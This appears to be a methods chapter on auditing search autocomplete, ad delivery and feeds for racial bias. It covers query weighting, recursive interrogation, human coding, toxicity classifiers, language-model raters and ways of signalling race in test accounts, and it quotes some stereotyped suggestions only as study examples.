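Baker and Potts assumed that the suggested questions came from other users. HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds* quotes their view that people had typed such questions "with a relatively high frequency", and that clicks then made the popular ones more popular. However, Ha and colleagues cite later research which suggests that search volume matters less than people assume and that some suggestions may not come from earlier searches, so the fact that a query returns suggestions doesn't prove that many people type it.

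A query that few people type may still be worth testing, because a hostile suggestion for a rare phrase shows that the company's filter let it through. But the share of invented queries that bring up offensive suggestions is not the share that users see. For example, an auditor might type 100 queries about a group. Ten of them are common and make up 90% of the searches, and one of those ten brings up an offensive suggestion. The other 90 are rare, and 27 of them bring up offensive suggestions. The plain average is 28 of 100, or 28%. Weighted by how often people type the queries, it is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%, or 12%.

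Auditors without access to search counts can sometimes approximate such weights. *Mining Search Engine Query Logs via Suggestion Sampling* (Bar-Yossef and Gurevich, 2008) presents two ways to sample suggestions using only the public search box. According to its abstract, one gives every suggestion the same chance of selection, while the other selects suggestions in proportion to their popularity. The first suits an audit of what the system contains, and the second suits an audit of what users are likely to see. Search engines have changed a great deal since 2008, so auditors would need to retest these methods today.

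A panel of volunteers who share their searches is a more direct source. Gleason and colleagues used one for image search and could see how often participants added a racial term. A panel can supply query templates in people's own words, with rough weights, although a few hundred people will rarely type the less common queries. An auditor with neither source can recalculate the result under several plausible weightings. If group A has more offensive suggestions than group B under all of them, the missing search counts matter less.

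### Using names instead of group terms

People often search for individuals, and a name can indicate race without stating it. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) examined the adverts shown in searches for people's names. In some of them, Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, asked whether the person had been arrested. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, got one of these adverts for her own name, although the company had no arrest record for her.

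For "Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery", Latanya Sweeney started with 63 first names. Earlier research had identified 61 of them, such as DeShawn and Jill, as given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies, and she added Latanya and Latisha herself. The adverts she was studying appeared only for exact combinations of first and last name, so she needed the names of real people. She found 2,184 full names by searching for a first name with a degree, as in "Ebony PhD", and through PeekYou, a site that lists people with an online presence. She checked the racial signal against photographs, which were available for 1,428 of these people. In the photographs, 88% of those with Black-identifying names appeared Black, and 96% of those with white-identifying names appeared white.

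Some names were ambiguous here too. Searches for "Kenya" returned the country, and "Diamond" returned so many other things that Sweeney dropped it. Other names were weaker signals of race, since only about half of the photographs for "Jamal" and "Leroy" showed Black people.

In September and October 2012, Sweeney searched for each full name once on Google and once on the Reuters website, where Google also supplied the adverts. She cleared the browser's history and cookies before each search.

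| | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Full names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Reuters: Instant Checkmate adverts | 488 | 638 |
| Reuters: adverts with the word "arrest" | 291 (60% of adverts) | 308 (48% of adverts) |
| Google: Instant Checkmate adverts | 366 | 66 |
| Google: adverts suggesting an arrest | 335 (92% of adverts) | 53 (80% of adverts) |

Sweeney compared the shares of adverts, and the differences on Google and Reuters are both statistically significant. The gap looks much larger when measured as a share of the names searched. On Google, 40% of Black-identifying names brought up an advert suggesting an arrest, compared with 4% of white-identifying names. On Reuters, the figures are 35% and 23%. Most of the difference on Google came from whether an Instant Checkmate advert appeared at all, which a comparison of the wording alone does not capture.

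That larger gap depends more on how Sweeney sampled the names. She included extra people with some white-identifying names to test whether online prominence affected the adverts. On PeekYou's scale of prominence, the white-identifying names averaged 6.5 and the Black-identifying names 4.4. But prominence does not seem to explain the whole gap. Among names with a score of 5, she counted 94 adverts for 158 Black-identifying names and 17 for 68 white-identifying names.

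Results varied widely between first names. On Reuters, 81% of the Instant Checkmate adverts for "Dustin", a white-identifying name, mentioned an arrest, compared with 25% of those for "Imani", a Black-identifying one. An auditor who had picked only these two names would have found the opposite of the overall result. This is a good reason to use dozens of first names per group and report the results for each. The first names are also units of the sample, as well as the 2,184 full names. Adding 50 more full names with the first name Dustin would make the estimate for Dustin more precise but would provide little information about other white-identifying names.

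Sweeney did not establish why the adverts differed. Instant Checkmate may have supplied different texts for different names, or Google's software may have learned that people clicked on arrest adverts more often when the name sounded Black. Instant Checkmate told her that it had assigned texts by last name. Both companies denied racial profiling, in statements that Stoyanovich and Wood reproduce in *Responsible Data Science*. A future audit could test the last-name explanation by searching only for pairs of real people who share a last name, one with a Black-sounding first name and one with a white-sounding first name, such as Latanya Jones and Jill Jones. If the gap persisted within those pairs, last names could not be the cause.

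Auditors can also test autocomplete with the names of people from different racial groups. A name avoids filters that react to words such as "Black" or "Hispanic", and it resembles what an employer or a new acquaintance might type. But completions for a real name may reflect that person's life. If someone's arrest was in the news, "arrested" appearing after their name isn't evidence of racial bias, so the auditor needs the names of many ordinary people in each group.

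### Following the suggestions further

A search box shows about ten suggestions at a time, and a person who picks one and keeps typing sees more. Recursive interrogation imitates this by entering each suggestion as a new query. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues introduced the method in *Auditing autocomplete* (2019), and the documentation for their program uses the query "abortion" as an example.

The first query is the root. Google's suggestions for it included "abortion pill" and "abortion laws 2019". The program entered each of these, and "abortion laws 2019" led to "abortion laws 2019 georgia". It repeated this up to a depth the user had set, here four. If every query returned ten new suggestions, four rounds would take 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries and return 11,110 suggestions. With a one-second pause between queries, the four rounds would take about 19 minutes. In practice, many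 suggestions repeat, and some return no further suggestions.

The program then turns the results into a network in which each query or suggestion is a point. An arrow runs from each query to every suggestion it produced, labelled with the suggestion's position in the list and the depth. A suggestion produced by several queries has several arrows pointing to it, which preserves some of the information that removing duplicates would discard. The program can also reduce each suggestion to its new words, so that the arrow runs from "laws 2019" to "georgia". In an audit for racial bias, this would make the networks for two groups easier to compare because it removes the group terms.

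Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, used the method to study bias by gender, age, party and office, but not by race. Although Haak posted the paper to a preprint server in January 2026, it first appeared at a conference in June 2022 and its data date from February of that year, so it describes Google before language models became common in search.

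The two researchers used the names of 55 German politicians as root queries. To widen the first level, they also typed each name followed by every letter from a to z, which can return up to 270 suggestions per name instead of ten. They continued to a depth of eight levels and collected 21,407 suggestions, 8,899 of which were unique after they removed the politicians' names.

When each suggestion is used as a new query, the results become more likely to leave the original topic with every step. One suggestion for the minister Volker Wissing was just "wissing", which is also a place name, and searching for it returned suggestions about the place. Haak and Schaer removed 210 suggestions from such branches. They removed another 610 by dropping the former minister Gerd Müller, because most of the suggestions for his name were about a more famous footballer. Queries containing "black" or "white"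 would need even stricter pruning. A chain that starts at "black hair" can reach "black hair dye" in one step and "best hair dye" in two, after which the suggestions no longer concern Black people.

Deeper levels seemed to change the result. Earlier studies, which used only the first list of suggestions, found fewer political suggestions for women than for men. In the full trees, women had a larger share of political suggestions. Haak and Schaer think the deeper levels explain the reversal, and that is possible, since first-level suggestions for politicians tend to be generic ones such as "age" or "husband". But the earlier studies also used only single-word suggestions and collected them over a long period. The finding is also weak. Its p-value was 0.045, and Haak and Schaer tested many combinations of personal attributes and topics. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty such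 tests would look significant by chance. Calculating the gap from the same crawl twice, once with only the first level and once with all eight, would be a simple way to isolate the effect of depth.

Auditors must also decide how much weight to give deeper suggestions. Haak and Schaer weighted all levels equally because they had no evidence on how often users reach each one. Suppose one in ten users who see a suggestion search for it. Of 1,000 people who type the root, 100 would see a second-level list and 10 a third-level list. An insult at the third level would then reach at most 1% as many people as an insult at the first. An equally weighted tree is therefore more useful for finding racial stereotypes that the filters missed than for estimating how many users see them.

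The results of a recursive audit still depend on the choice of roots. Haak and Schaer found 800 different suggestions for Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, and 48 for Andreas Bovenschulte, who led one of Germany's smallest states. In an earlier study of political searches, *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (2018), Robertson also found that the variety of suggestions depended on the root. If an auditor pools all suggestions, the roots with the largest trees dominate the result. The auditor can prevent this by calculating a share for each root and then averaging the shares. Haak and Schaer did so by comparing politicians rather than individual suggestions.

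Recursive interrogation works by following suggestions, so the 77 "Hispanic" queries that returned no suggestions on YouTube would give it little or nothing to follow. The seven that returned some would lead to "Mexican" or "Latina" only if YouTube happened to connect the terms. Adding letters to the root query may fill some of the gaps. For the rest, the auditor has to find out which words people use for the group and start again from those.

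## Judging whether a suggestion is racially biased

Once the queries have run, the auditor has a file of suggestions and must decide which ones are biased. People can label each suggestion by fixed rules, or a researcher can read a smaller number closely for their social meaning. Software can score the whole file for toxicity or sentiment, and a language model can rate or rank it. Suggestions like these cause trouble for at least one of the four methods:

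| Suggestion | Why it is hard to judge |
|---|---|
| "why are asian kids so good at math" | A stereotype in polite, even flattering words |
| "how often should a black man wash his hair" | A practical question about textured hair, or a hint about hygiene |
| "black woman can't buy a dress" | Sounds like an insult, but the top video shows shop staff discriminating |
| "black people hairstyles" | Harmless, but some software reacts to the word "black" |

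Ha and colleagues found the suggestions about washing hair and buying a dress on YouTube. The other two are invented.

### Coding by hand

Human coders label the suggestions independently, using a codebook that defines each label and gives examples. The labels limit what the coders can find. In *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, written for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2020) sorted 5,365 suggestions into those that were slanderous or demeaning, such as a claim that someone is ugly, and those that were false, such as a claim that someone is dead. Neither label clearly fits the suggestion about Asian children and maths, so an audit for racial bias needs a separate label for stereotypes, whether or not they are insulting.

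Auditors check a codebook by measuring how often coders agree, but the raw percentage can mislead when offensive suggestions are rare. Suppose two coders agree on 90 of 100 suggestions, and each marks 10 as offensive. By chance, both would choose "harmless" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "offensive" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here 0.44 is a better description than 90%, because the coders agree on only five offensive suggestions and each marks another five that the other considers harmless.

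Auditors should also calculate kappa separately for each racial group. If coders agree about suggestions on white people but not about those on Black people, the comparison between the groups uses labels that are less reliable for one group than for the other.

Coders can agree with each other and still mislabel suggestions. One French slur for Black women contains the name of a species of monkey, and two coders who didn't know this use of the word could both label it harmless. Coders from the group concerned are more likely to catch such references. A simple check is to have a second team, including people from that group, relabel a random sample of both "offensive" and "harmless" suggestions.

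### When people disagree about what is acceptable

Some disagreement between coders comes from how much context they see. Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020), in *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, ran experiments with crowdworkers in which they varied the typed text, the searcher's possible intention and the list of suggestions. They distinguished suggestions that are problematic on their own from those that are problematic only in combination with what the user typed. For example, "monkey costume" is harmless by itself but not when it appears after someone types a Black footballer's name. Coders who see only the suggestions would miss this problem. Olteanu and colleagues warn that ordinary labelling practices can lead coders to miss such cases, so coders should see the typed query and the rest of the list.

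People also disagree about which suggestions are unacceptable. For *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026), Shagun Jhaver, who also worked on the YouTube study, interviewed 20 regular users of search engines about what companies should remove. They broadly agreed on removing overtly inappropriate suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content, and some also wanted companies to act on stereotypes about identity. They saw moderation as a compromise between quality and access to diverse views, but struggled to say how to balance the two. Twenty interviews can't show how common each view is, but they suggest that a codebook will not settle every case.

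Auditors can keep each coder's label instead of only the majority label. Suppose five coders label 100 suggestions about each of two groups. All five object to 6 suggestions about group A and 5 about group B, but at least one coder objects to 30 about group A and 12 about group B. The groups are nearly equal in overt abuse but differ in suggestions whose meaning the coders dispute. A majority vote would hide this difference because it gives only one number for each group.

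### Close reading

Close reading suits the disputed cases. The researcher asks what a suggestion assumes, who would say it and what a user finds after clicking. Ha and colleagues used a form called critical discourse analysis, which examines how language expresses and maintains social hierarchies. This kind of reading lets a researcher recognise "good at math" as a stereotype that treats all Asian people as alike, and establish that a video about a dress criticises racism.

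The method is slow, and the YouTube team had roughly 2,000 videos to watch. It also depends on the reader, who may find prejudice because they expect it. Considering the context can also lead an auditor to excuse too much, since many people see a suggestion without ever opening the video. The auditor can address this by recording one judgement for the words alone and another for the words with the video.

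To test a close reading, the researcher can turn it into a rule, such as "count a question about hair as a hygiene stereotype only if it implies that the person is dirty". The researcher and a second reader then separately apply the rule to suggestions they haven't discussed. If they often disagree, the interpretation may still be useful, but a count of how often the theme appears is not reliable.

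### Toxicity and sentiment classifiers

Classifiers can score thousands of suggestions in minutes and give identical text the same score. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial classifiers that platforms and researchers use. The test texts had been labelled by people as hateful or harmless, with equal numbers of each. They came from four collections, including ToxiGen, which contains implicit hate speech, some of it machine-written, and Civil Comments, which contains longer and more explicit comments by real people.

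| Service | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 39.1% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 63.9% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, owned by Google's parent) | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.9% | 3.3% |

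The fifth service, OpenAI's, is missing here because its published error rates for ToxiGen do not match its published accuracy.

Perspective, a popular tool in academic research, missed three-quarters of the implicit hate. One ToxiGen text ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, which is plainly racist, but it contains no slur and names no group. Search suggestions may be even harder to classify because a typical one has only five or six words, which provide far less context than the 48-word average in Civil Comments.

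The opposite error is to flag harmless text because it mentions a group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also flagged speech that opposes racism, as well as slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. The tests took place between March and August 2024, so the rates may have changed.

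Such errors can make a racial gap appear where none exists. Suppose 10% of suggestions about each of two groups are truly offensive, and a classifier catches half of them for both. It wrongly flags 20% of the harmless suggestions about group A but only 2% of those about group B. It will then flag 10% × 50% + 90% × 20% = 23% of the suggestions about group A and 6.8% of those about group B. An auditor who trusted the flags would report a gap of 16 percentage points.

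A hand-labelled sample from the auditor's own file reveals the problem if it covers each group and includes suggestions that the classifier did not flag. The auditor can then estimate the true rate as (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate). For group A this gives (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = 10%, which is the true rate. However, the formula is reliable only when the error rates are precise. If the sample has 200 harmless suggestions for group A, the 20% false alarm rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 24%. With a classifier this weak, the auditor should label a larger random sample by hand and use those labels directly.

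Swapping the group term is a quicker check. Hartmann and colleagues wrote 34 pairs of neutral sentences that differed only in the group they named and compared the scores. An auditor could put each group into "[group] people hairstyles" and "[group] people in history". If the score rises for "black", the classifier is reacting to the word. The sentences need to be neutral because some phrases change meaning with the group. "Why do black people like watermelon" draws on a racist stereotype that the same question about white people does not, so a good rater should score them differently.

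Sentiment classifiers label text as positive, neutral or negative. They would probably label "good at math" positive and miss the stereotype. They might label "why are black people so underpaid" negative, although someone concerned about discrimination could have written it. Auditors can use sentiment to describe the tone of suggestions, but they need another measure for prejudice.

### Language models as raters

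A language model can follow a written definition of bias, and it may recognise a polite stereotype that a toxicity classifier misses. In *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs*, Haak, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to score 9,057 suggestions from Google and Bing on US political topics from 0 (not biased) to 100 (very biased). It scored 81% of them between 0 and 10, and most of the rest at exactly 20, 30 or 50. The researchers counted the 1,729 suggestions that scored above 10 as biased but considered the scores too coarse for ranking the suggestions.

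The researchers then showed the model two biased suggestions at a time and asked which was more biased. They turned the answers into scores with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Every suggestion starts at 1,200 points. The one judged more biased wins the comparison and takes points from the other, more if the result was unexpected. If a suggestion with 1,300 points is compared with one with 1,200, its chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1,200 − 1,300)/400)), or 64%. With the study's maximum of 16 points per comparison, it gains 16 × 0.36 = 5.8 points if it wins and loses 16 × 0.64 = 10.2 if it does not. Comparing every pair would have taken almost 1.5 million comparisons. The researchers ran eight rounds, or 6,916 comparisons, because a simulation had shown little benefit from more.

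The definition of bias in the prompt matters as much as the scoring. The model had to consider political ideology, insults, false information and whether a child could read the text. The ten suggestions it rated most biased included "muslims dogs" and "feminism ruined movies". A prompt for auditing racial bias should cover only race and specify how to treat flattering stereotypes, practical questions and quotations.

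Elo scores are also relative. One suggestion gains the points another loses, so the average stays at 1,200 however offensive the suggestions are. If an auditor ranked suggestions about Black people and white people in separate pools, both groups would average 1,200 and appear equal. Auditors need to rank suggestions about all groups in the same pool and use a hand-labelled sample to find the score at which bias becomes unacceptable.

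Haak and colleagues looked through the ranking and mostly agreed with it, but they did not compare it with independent human labels for bias. They made that comparison only for how simple a text is, where the model and people reached a kappa of 0.66. That result may not carry over to racial bias.

A later study, *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025), tested ranking on labelled bias data and found little advantage over asking for a score. GPT-5-mini sorted lists of ten texts from most to least biased, which yields 45 comparisons per request. On 3,673 news sentences labelled by experts, ranking identified biased sentences with 80.3% accuracy, compared with 78.0% when the model judged each sentence directly. On Reddit posts about minorities and other groups, the correlation with human ratings was 0.537 for ranking and 0.542 for direct scores.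 Ranking did somewhat better among the critical and discriminatory posts (0.536 against 0.505). Haak and Schaer note that the models may have seen the labelled data during training, which is another reason to validate on newly collected suggestions.

Haak and Schaer counted every sentence above the midpoint of the ranking as biased. That might work for news data with many biased sentences. The same cutoff would mark roughly half the search suggestions in a file as biased, even if all were harmless.

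Comparing answers can make a rater less accurate. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) tested language models as judges of other models' answers. On a set of examples designed to mislead, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 52% of the time when it scored answers separately and 36% when it compared them. The stronger GPT-4o fell only from 88% to 86%, and comparing answers raised its accuracy from 52% to 69% on another test. These tasks did not involve race, but a model that associates "black" with offence could use the group term to decide close comparisons. Including the neutral swapped sentences in the ranking would expose this. If the model regularly ranks "black people hairstyles" as more offensive than "white people hairstyles", the ranking is unreliable.

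Haak has since applied pairwise ranking to about 47,000 suggestions for the names of 352 US politicians, according to *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions*, Bruns's (2025) report from a conference. Politicians' ethnicity appeared to affect the suggestions differently on Google and Bing. The overall patterns held across several versions of the language models, which makes random errors a less likely explanation. But models trained on similar text may share the same biases, so their agreement cannot replace a comparison with people's judgments.

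### How filtering distorts the scores

All these methods score only what the search box displays, and companies filter suggestions about some groups more than others. *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2023) compared Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and found heavy moderation of suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and "communities or peoples", but less for age and gender. Yahoo was the most permissive, completing "why are Jews so" with words such as "cheap" and "rich". *Algorithmic probing* (Rogers, 2023) found that Google moderated English more heavily than southern European and Balkan languages.

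Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, extended this work to China's main search engine. In November 2023 they entered "why are [group] so" for 146 social groups, in English on Google and in two Chinese versions on Baidu, and collected over 2,000 completions. Baidu gave completions for every nationality and almost all of the 30 groups in the category "peoples", which included Africans and Asians. Google gave them for about half of the 47 nationalities and 9 of the 30 peoples. It gave none for some groups, including "Black Americans" and "Asian kids", which the researchers attribute to an effort to avoid stereotypes. The groups without completions on Baidu were often ones that are probably unfamiliar in China, such as hipsters.

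Many completions no longer fitted the query (53% on Google and 41% on Baidu). For "why are schoolgirls so", for instance, a search engine might return "why are teenagers so depressed". Liu and colleagues excluded these mismatched completions and had GPT-4 label the sentiment of the rest. More than half were negative in every category with results, except nationalities on Google.

That figure is weak evidence of how Google treats racial groups. It covers at most 9 of the 30 peoples and excludes the groups that Google filtered completely. The "why are [group] so" template probably also raised the share of negative completions. The researchers reported no check of GPT-4's labels against human ones and conceded that the model might be inaccurate for Chinese. The data also predate the recent spread of suggestions written by language models, so the study is best read as a record of how unevenly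 two search engines answered in 2023.

Suppose an auditor wants to see how filtering suggestions about one group affects the scores, and types 100 queries about each of two groups, A and B. Without a filter, 80 of the queries about each group would return one suggestion each, and 20 of those 80 suggestions would be offensive. The company filters only suggestions about group A, using either a precise filter that removes 16 of the 20 offensive suggestions or a blunt one that removes three-quarters of all suggestions, offensive or not.

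| | Queries answered | Offensive suggestions | Unanswered queries not counted | Unanswered queries counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, no filter | 80 | 20 | 25% | 20% |
| Group A, precise filter | 64 | 4 | 6% | 4% |
| Group A, blunt filter | 20 | 5 | 25% | 5% |

If the auditor ignores unanswered queries, the groups look identical under the blunt filter, although queries about group B produce four times as many insults. Counting the unanswered queries corrects this but makes the blunt filter look almost as good as the precise one, even though the blunt filter also removed 45 of the 60 harmless suggestions about group A. An auditor should report the share of queries answered alongside both rates.

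The auditor cannot tell from either rate that the two groups attracted equal hostility before filtering, and can only set limits on the unfiltered share of insults. With the blunt filter, 80 queries about group A are blank. If none of the blanks hides an insult, the unfiltered share is 5%, and if all of them do, it is 85%. For group B, the range is 20% to 40%. Because the ranges overlap, the auditor cannot tell which group would fare worse without the filter. Even these limits assume that filtering leaves a blank. If the search box shows its next candidate instead, a harmless suggestion replaces the insult and the auditor sees no sign of filtering.

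Missing suggestions can also have a technical cause. In the AlgorithmWatch experiment, Bing seemed to give relatively few slanderous or false suggestions, but Kayser-Bril noted that it responded very slowly, so some suggestions may never have appeared in the browser. Of the 1,117 queries on four search engines, 762 brought up at least one suggestion, and among these Bing gave more slanderous suggestions than Google.

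A language model that writes suggestions may refuse in words instead of leaving a blank. Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*, gave three language models the same kind of query and distinguished full refusals, partial refusals and answers. For peoples and ethnicities, one model refused fully in 90.9% of cases. Another refused fully in only 5.1% and partially in 82.8%, often repeating an insult and then criticising itself for it. Those models are now old, but the three labels remain useful because counting a partial refusal as unanswered would hide any insult it showed the user.

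### Typing slurs into TikTok's search

Filters can also block a query before it returns any results. TikTok restricts searches that break its rules, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online hate, found racist and sexist slurs that still returned results. For *Recommending Hate* (2025), Matlach, Castillo and colleagues searched for 12 of these slurs in July and August 2024, three each in English, French, German and Hungarian. In each language, one slur targeted Black women, one Romani women and one Arab or Muslim women. The researchers coded the first 25 results for each slur, a total of 300 images and videos. These were search results rather than suggestions, but the coding problem is similar.

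ISD reports that TikTok perpetuated harmful stereotypes in 197 of the 300 results. These videos showed people who presumably belonged to the group the slur targets, many of them ordinary users, so 197 is not a count of hateful videos. According to ISD, the harm is that matching these videos to the slur labels the people in them with it and leads anyone searching for abuse to possible victims. Only 10 of the 300 results contained the full slur in the video, its description, its sound or the top comments. Five of those were openly hateful, two criticised the slur and three were unrelated to it.

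The team also tried to work out why each of the other 290 results appeared. Of these, 118 contained part of the slur, 82 contained a related word or translation, and 28 contained a word with similar spelling, such as "Nigeria" for a German slur against Black women. For the remaining 62, the coders found no link in the text.

All 12 prompts were slurs, and ISD reports no neutral prompts for comparison. The study can therefore show that slurs led to videos of the people they insult, a serious failure whatever the cause, but not how much the insult contributed. One Hungarian prompt combined a vulgar word for a woman with a word for Romani people that some Romani people use for themselves and others find derogatory. It brought up Romani creators who used the ethnic term, most of them women, and ISD concluded that the algorithm had linked the sexist insult to Romani women. But searching for the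 ethnic term alone might also have brought up mostly women.

Researchers could follow up by searching for the ethnic term alone, the sexist insult alone and both together, then having coders label the videos without knowing which search produced them. Suppose Romani women appear in 12 of 25 videos for the ethnic term, 1 of 25 for the insult and 20 of 25 for both together. Adding the insult would have brought up eight more videos of Romani women, which would support ISD's explanation if it happened repeatedly. If the ethnic term alone already brought up 20, ordinary word matching would explain the result. In that case, TikTok could stop the harm by blocking the full slur, without retraining its ranking system.

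## Giving a test account a race

To find out whether a feed differs by race, an auditor needs accounts that the platform will associate with different races. Sign-up forms seldom include a question about race. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023) examined the profile that Google keeps for choosing adverts, in which the demographic details that users had reported themselves were age, gender and language. Platforms can still sort people by apparent race. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* reports that Facebook placed some users in racial or ethnic "affinity groups", and that journalists showed how easily advertisers could exclude those groups from housing and job adverts.

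Auditors of chatbots can state a race in the prompt. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) added "Black", "Hispanic" or "White" to requests for housing advice and compared the answers with those given when the same requests mentioned no race. A test account on a video or property site usually has no field for race, so the auditor has to signal it indirectly, and every such signal also conveys other things.

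| Race signal | What else it may convey | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Education, income, age, immigrant background | Ask people what they infer from the name |
| Photograph | Gender, age, wealth | Ask people to rate each picture for all of these |
| Location | Income, local jobs and shops | Look up the address in a geolocation service and in census data |
| Language or dialect | Region, education, recent immigration | Ask speakers of the language to judge samples |
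| Accounts followed | Interests, politics, age | Compare with audience figures for those accounts |
| Browsing history | Income, interests, plans to buy something | Compare with audience figures for those sites |

The chatbot study's control is worth copying. A blank account, with initials for a name and a landscape for a picture, shows what the platform does when it has little information about race. If management jobs fill 25% of the "white" account's feed, 24% of the blank account's and 10% of the "Black" account's, the racial gap arises mainly because the platform shows the "Black" account a smaller share of these jobs than it shows the blank one.

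### What a name conveys

Researchers know more about names than about other signals of race, because hiring and housing experiments have relied on them for decades. But they have often chosen the names carelessly. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found 89 such experiments since 1970, and researchers had tested how people perceived the names in fewer than one in five.

Birth records from New York state show that a first name can be an imprecise signal of race. Between 1994 and 2012, 80% of children named Jamal had Black mothers, but only 56% of those named Keisha did. Last names add little information, since only nine of the 1,000 most common in the United States belong mostly to Black people. Only 18.9% of Black children born in New York in those years had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did, so an account called DaShawn may not represent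 most Black users.

Names also differ by class. About 92% each of the children named DaQuan and Jabari had Black mothers, but 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had some college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'. Gaddis asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various names. They were less likely to identify a name as Black if it was common among highly educated Black mothers (Jalen, Nia) than if it was common among less educated ones (DaShawn, Tanisha). An auditor who picks the names that people most readily identify as Black may therefore also pick names that suggest less education.

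Choosing a weaker signal of race can hide discrimination. Suppose the share of management jobs a platform shows is 10 percentage points lower for accounts it classifies as Black than for all others. If it classifies 70% of the accounts with "Black" names and 5% of those with "white" names as Black, the auditor will measure a gap of only 10 × (0.70 − 0.05) = 6.5 points.

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents guessed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with white or Asian names. When one survey stated each person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with white names, though the gap was much smaller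 when the degree came from an Ivy League university. Giving every test account the same prestigious university would therefore probably reduce the difference in perceived class without removing it.

Matching names by perceived class is also difficult. In the largest of these surveys, respondents rated a few white names below middle class and a few Black names above it, but most of the ratings for the two groups did not overlap. An auditor who used only matched names would have to rely on unusual examples from each group.

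A small survey can at least remove the names that people misread. For *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas*, 100 Americans guessed the race and gender behind 31 names, and the researchers used 24 names that at least 80% of them identified correctly. The survey should also ask about class, since Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) warn in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* that names may signal education, income and citizenship. A list tested on Americans should be tested again before it is used elsewhere. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* points out that some names give no clear signal of origin, and that the signals that matter depend on the social setting.

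These surveys measure what race people infer from a name, which is what matters when a landlord opens an email. A recommender may instead associate a name with the past behaviour of users who have it. For such software, birth records could be a better guide than a survey. Jabari and DaQuan are equally strong signals of race in those records, even if people more readily identify one of them as Black.

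### Photographs, places and language

A photograph usually signals race more clearly than a name does, but photographs are harder to match across groups. Edelman and Luca's *Digital Discrimination* studied the rental site Airbnb, where hosts' pictures could reveal gender, age and other aspects of appearance along with race. With only one picture per group, an auditor could not separate the effect of race from the effects of other differences between the two faces. An auditor needs many faces per group, matched by raters for age, expression and apparent wealth.

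A test account's location can indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated. *Targeted Ads* used US zip codes as a proxy for race and other social characteristics, and compared adverts both within and between neighbourhoods. Comparisons within a neighbourhood show how much adverts vary when the local population is the same. Differences between neighbourhoods may reflect income rather than race, so it is better to pair a mostly Black district with a mostly white one of similar income. One pair of districts is not enough, because racial steering can vary substantially from city to city, as *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) found in an audit of seven language models in four cities.

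Auditors should also check that the platform detects the intended location. In *Before & After*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) routed test browsers through the Netherlands, Greece and the United States, and used two geolocation services to confirm the country. An audit of neighbourhoods needs a more precise location than a country or even a city, so the auditor may have to enter a zip code on the site itself.

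Speech can convey race quickly. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners identified a speaker's race from a single word more often than chance. It also describes a telephone audit of housing that varied callers' race, class and gender. White middle-class callers reached agents most often, while Black women who spoke a vernacular dialect did worst on every measure. The dialect conveyed class as well as race, and its effect differed by gender.

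Most test accounts don't speak or post, which leaves the language setting to signal race. Setting it to Spanish may suggest that the user is Hispanic, but many Hispanic Americans use apps in English, and such an account represents them poorly. A Spanish setting also gives the platform a reason other than race to recommend different videos.

### Follows and browsing histories

An auditor can also have an account follow creators with many Black followers, or visit websites with a disproportionately Black audience. *Privacy Limitations Of Interest-based Advertising On The Web* (2022) compared the sites visited each week by computers labelled as white, Black, Asian or other. Visits to the most popular sites differed significantly by both race and income. A browsing history of sites popular with Black users may therefore also suggest a lower income, unless the auditor selects sites whose audiences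 have similar incomes.

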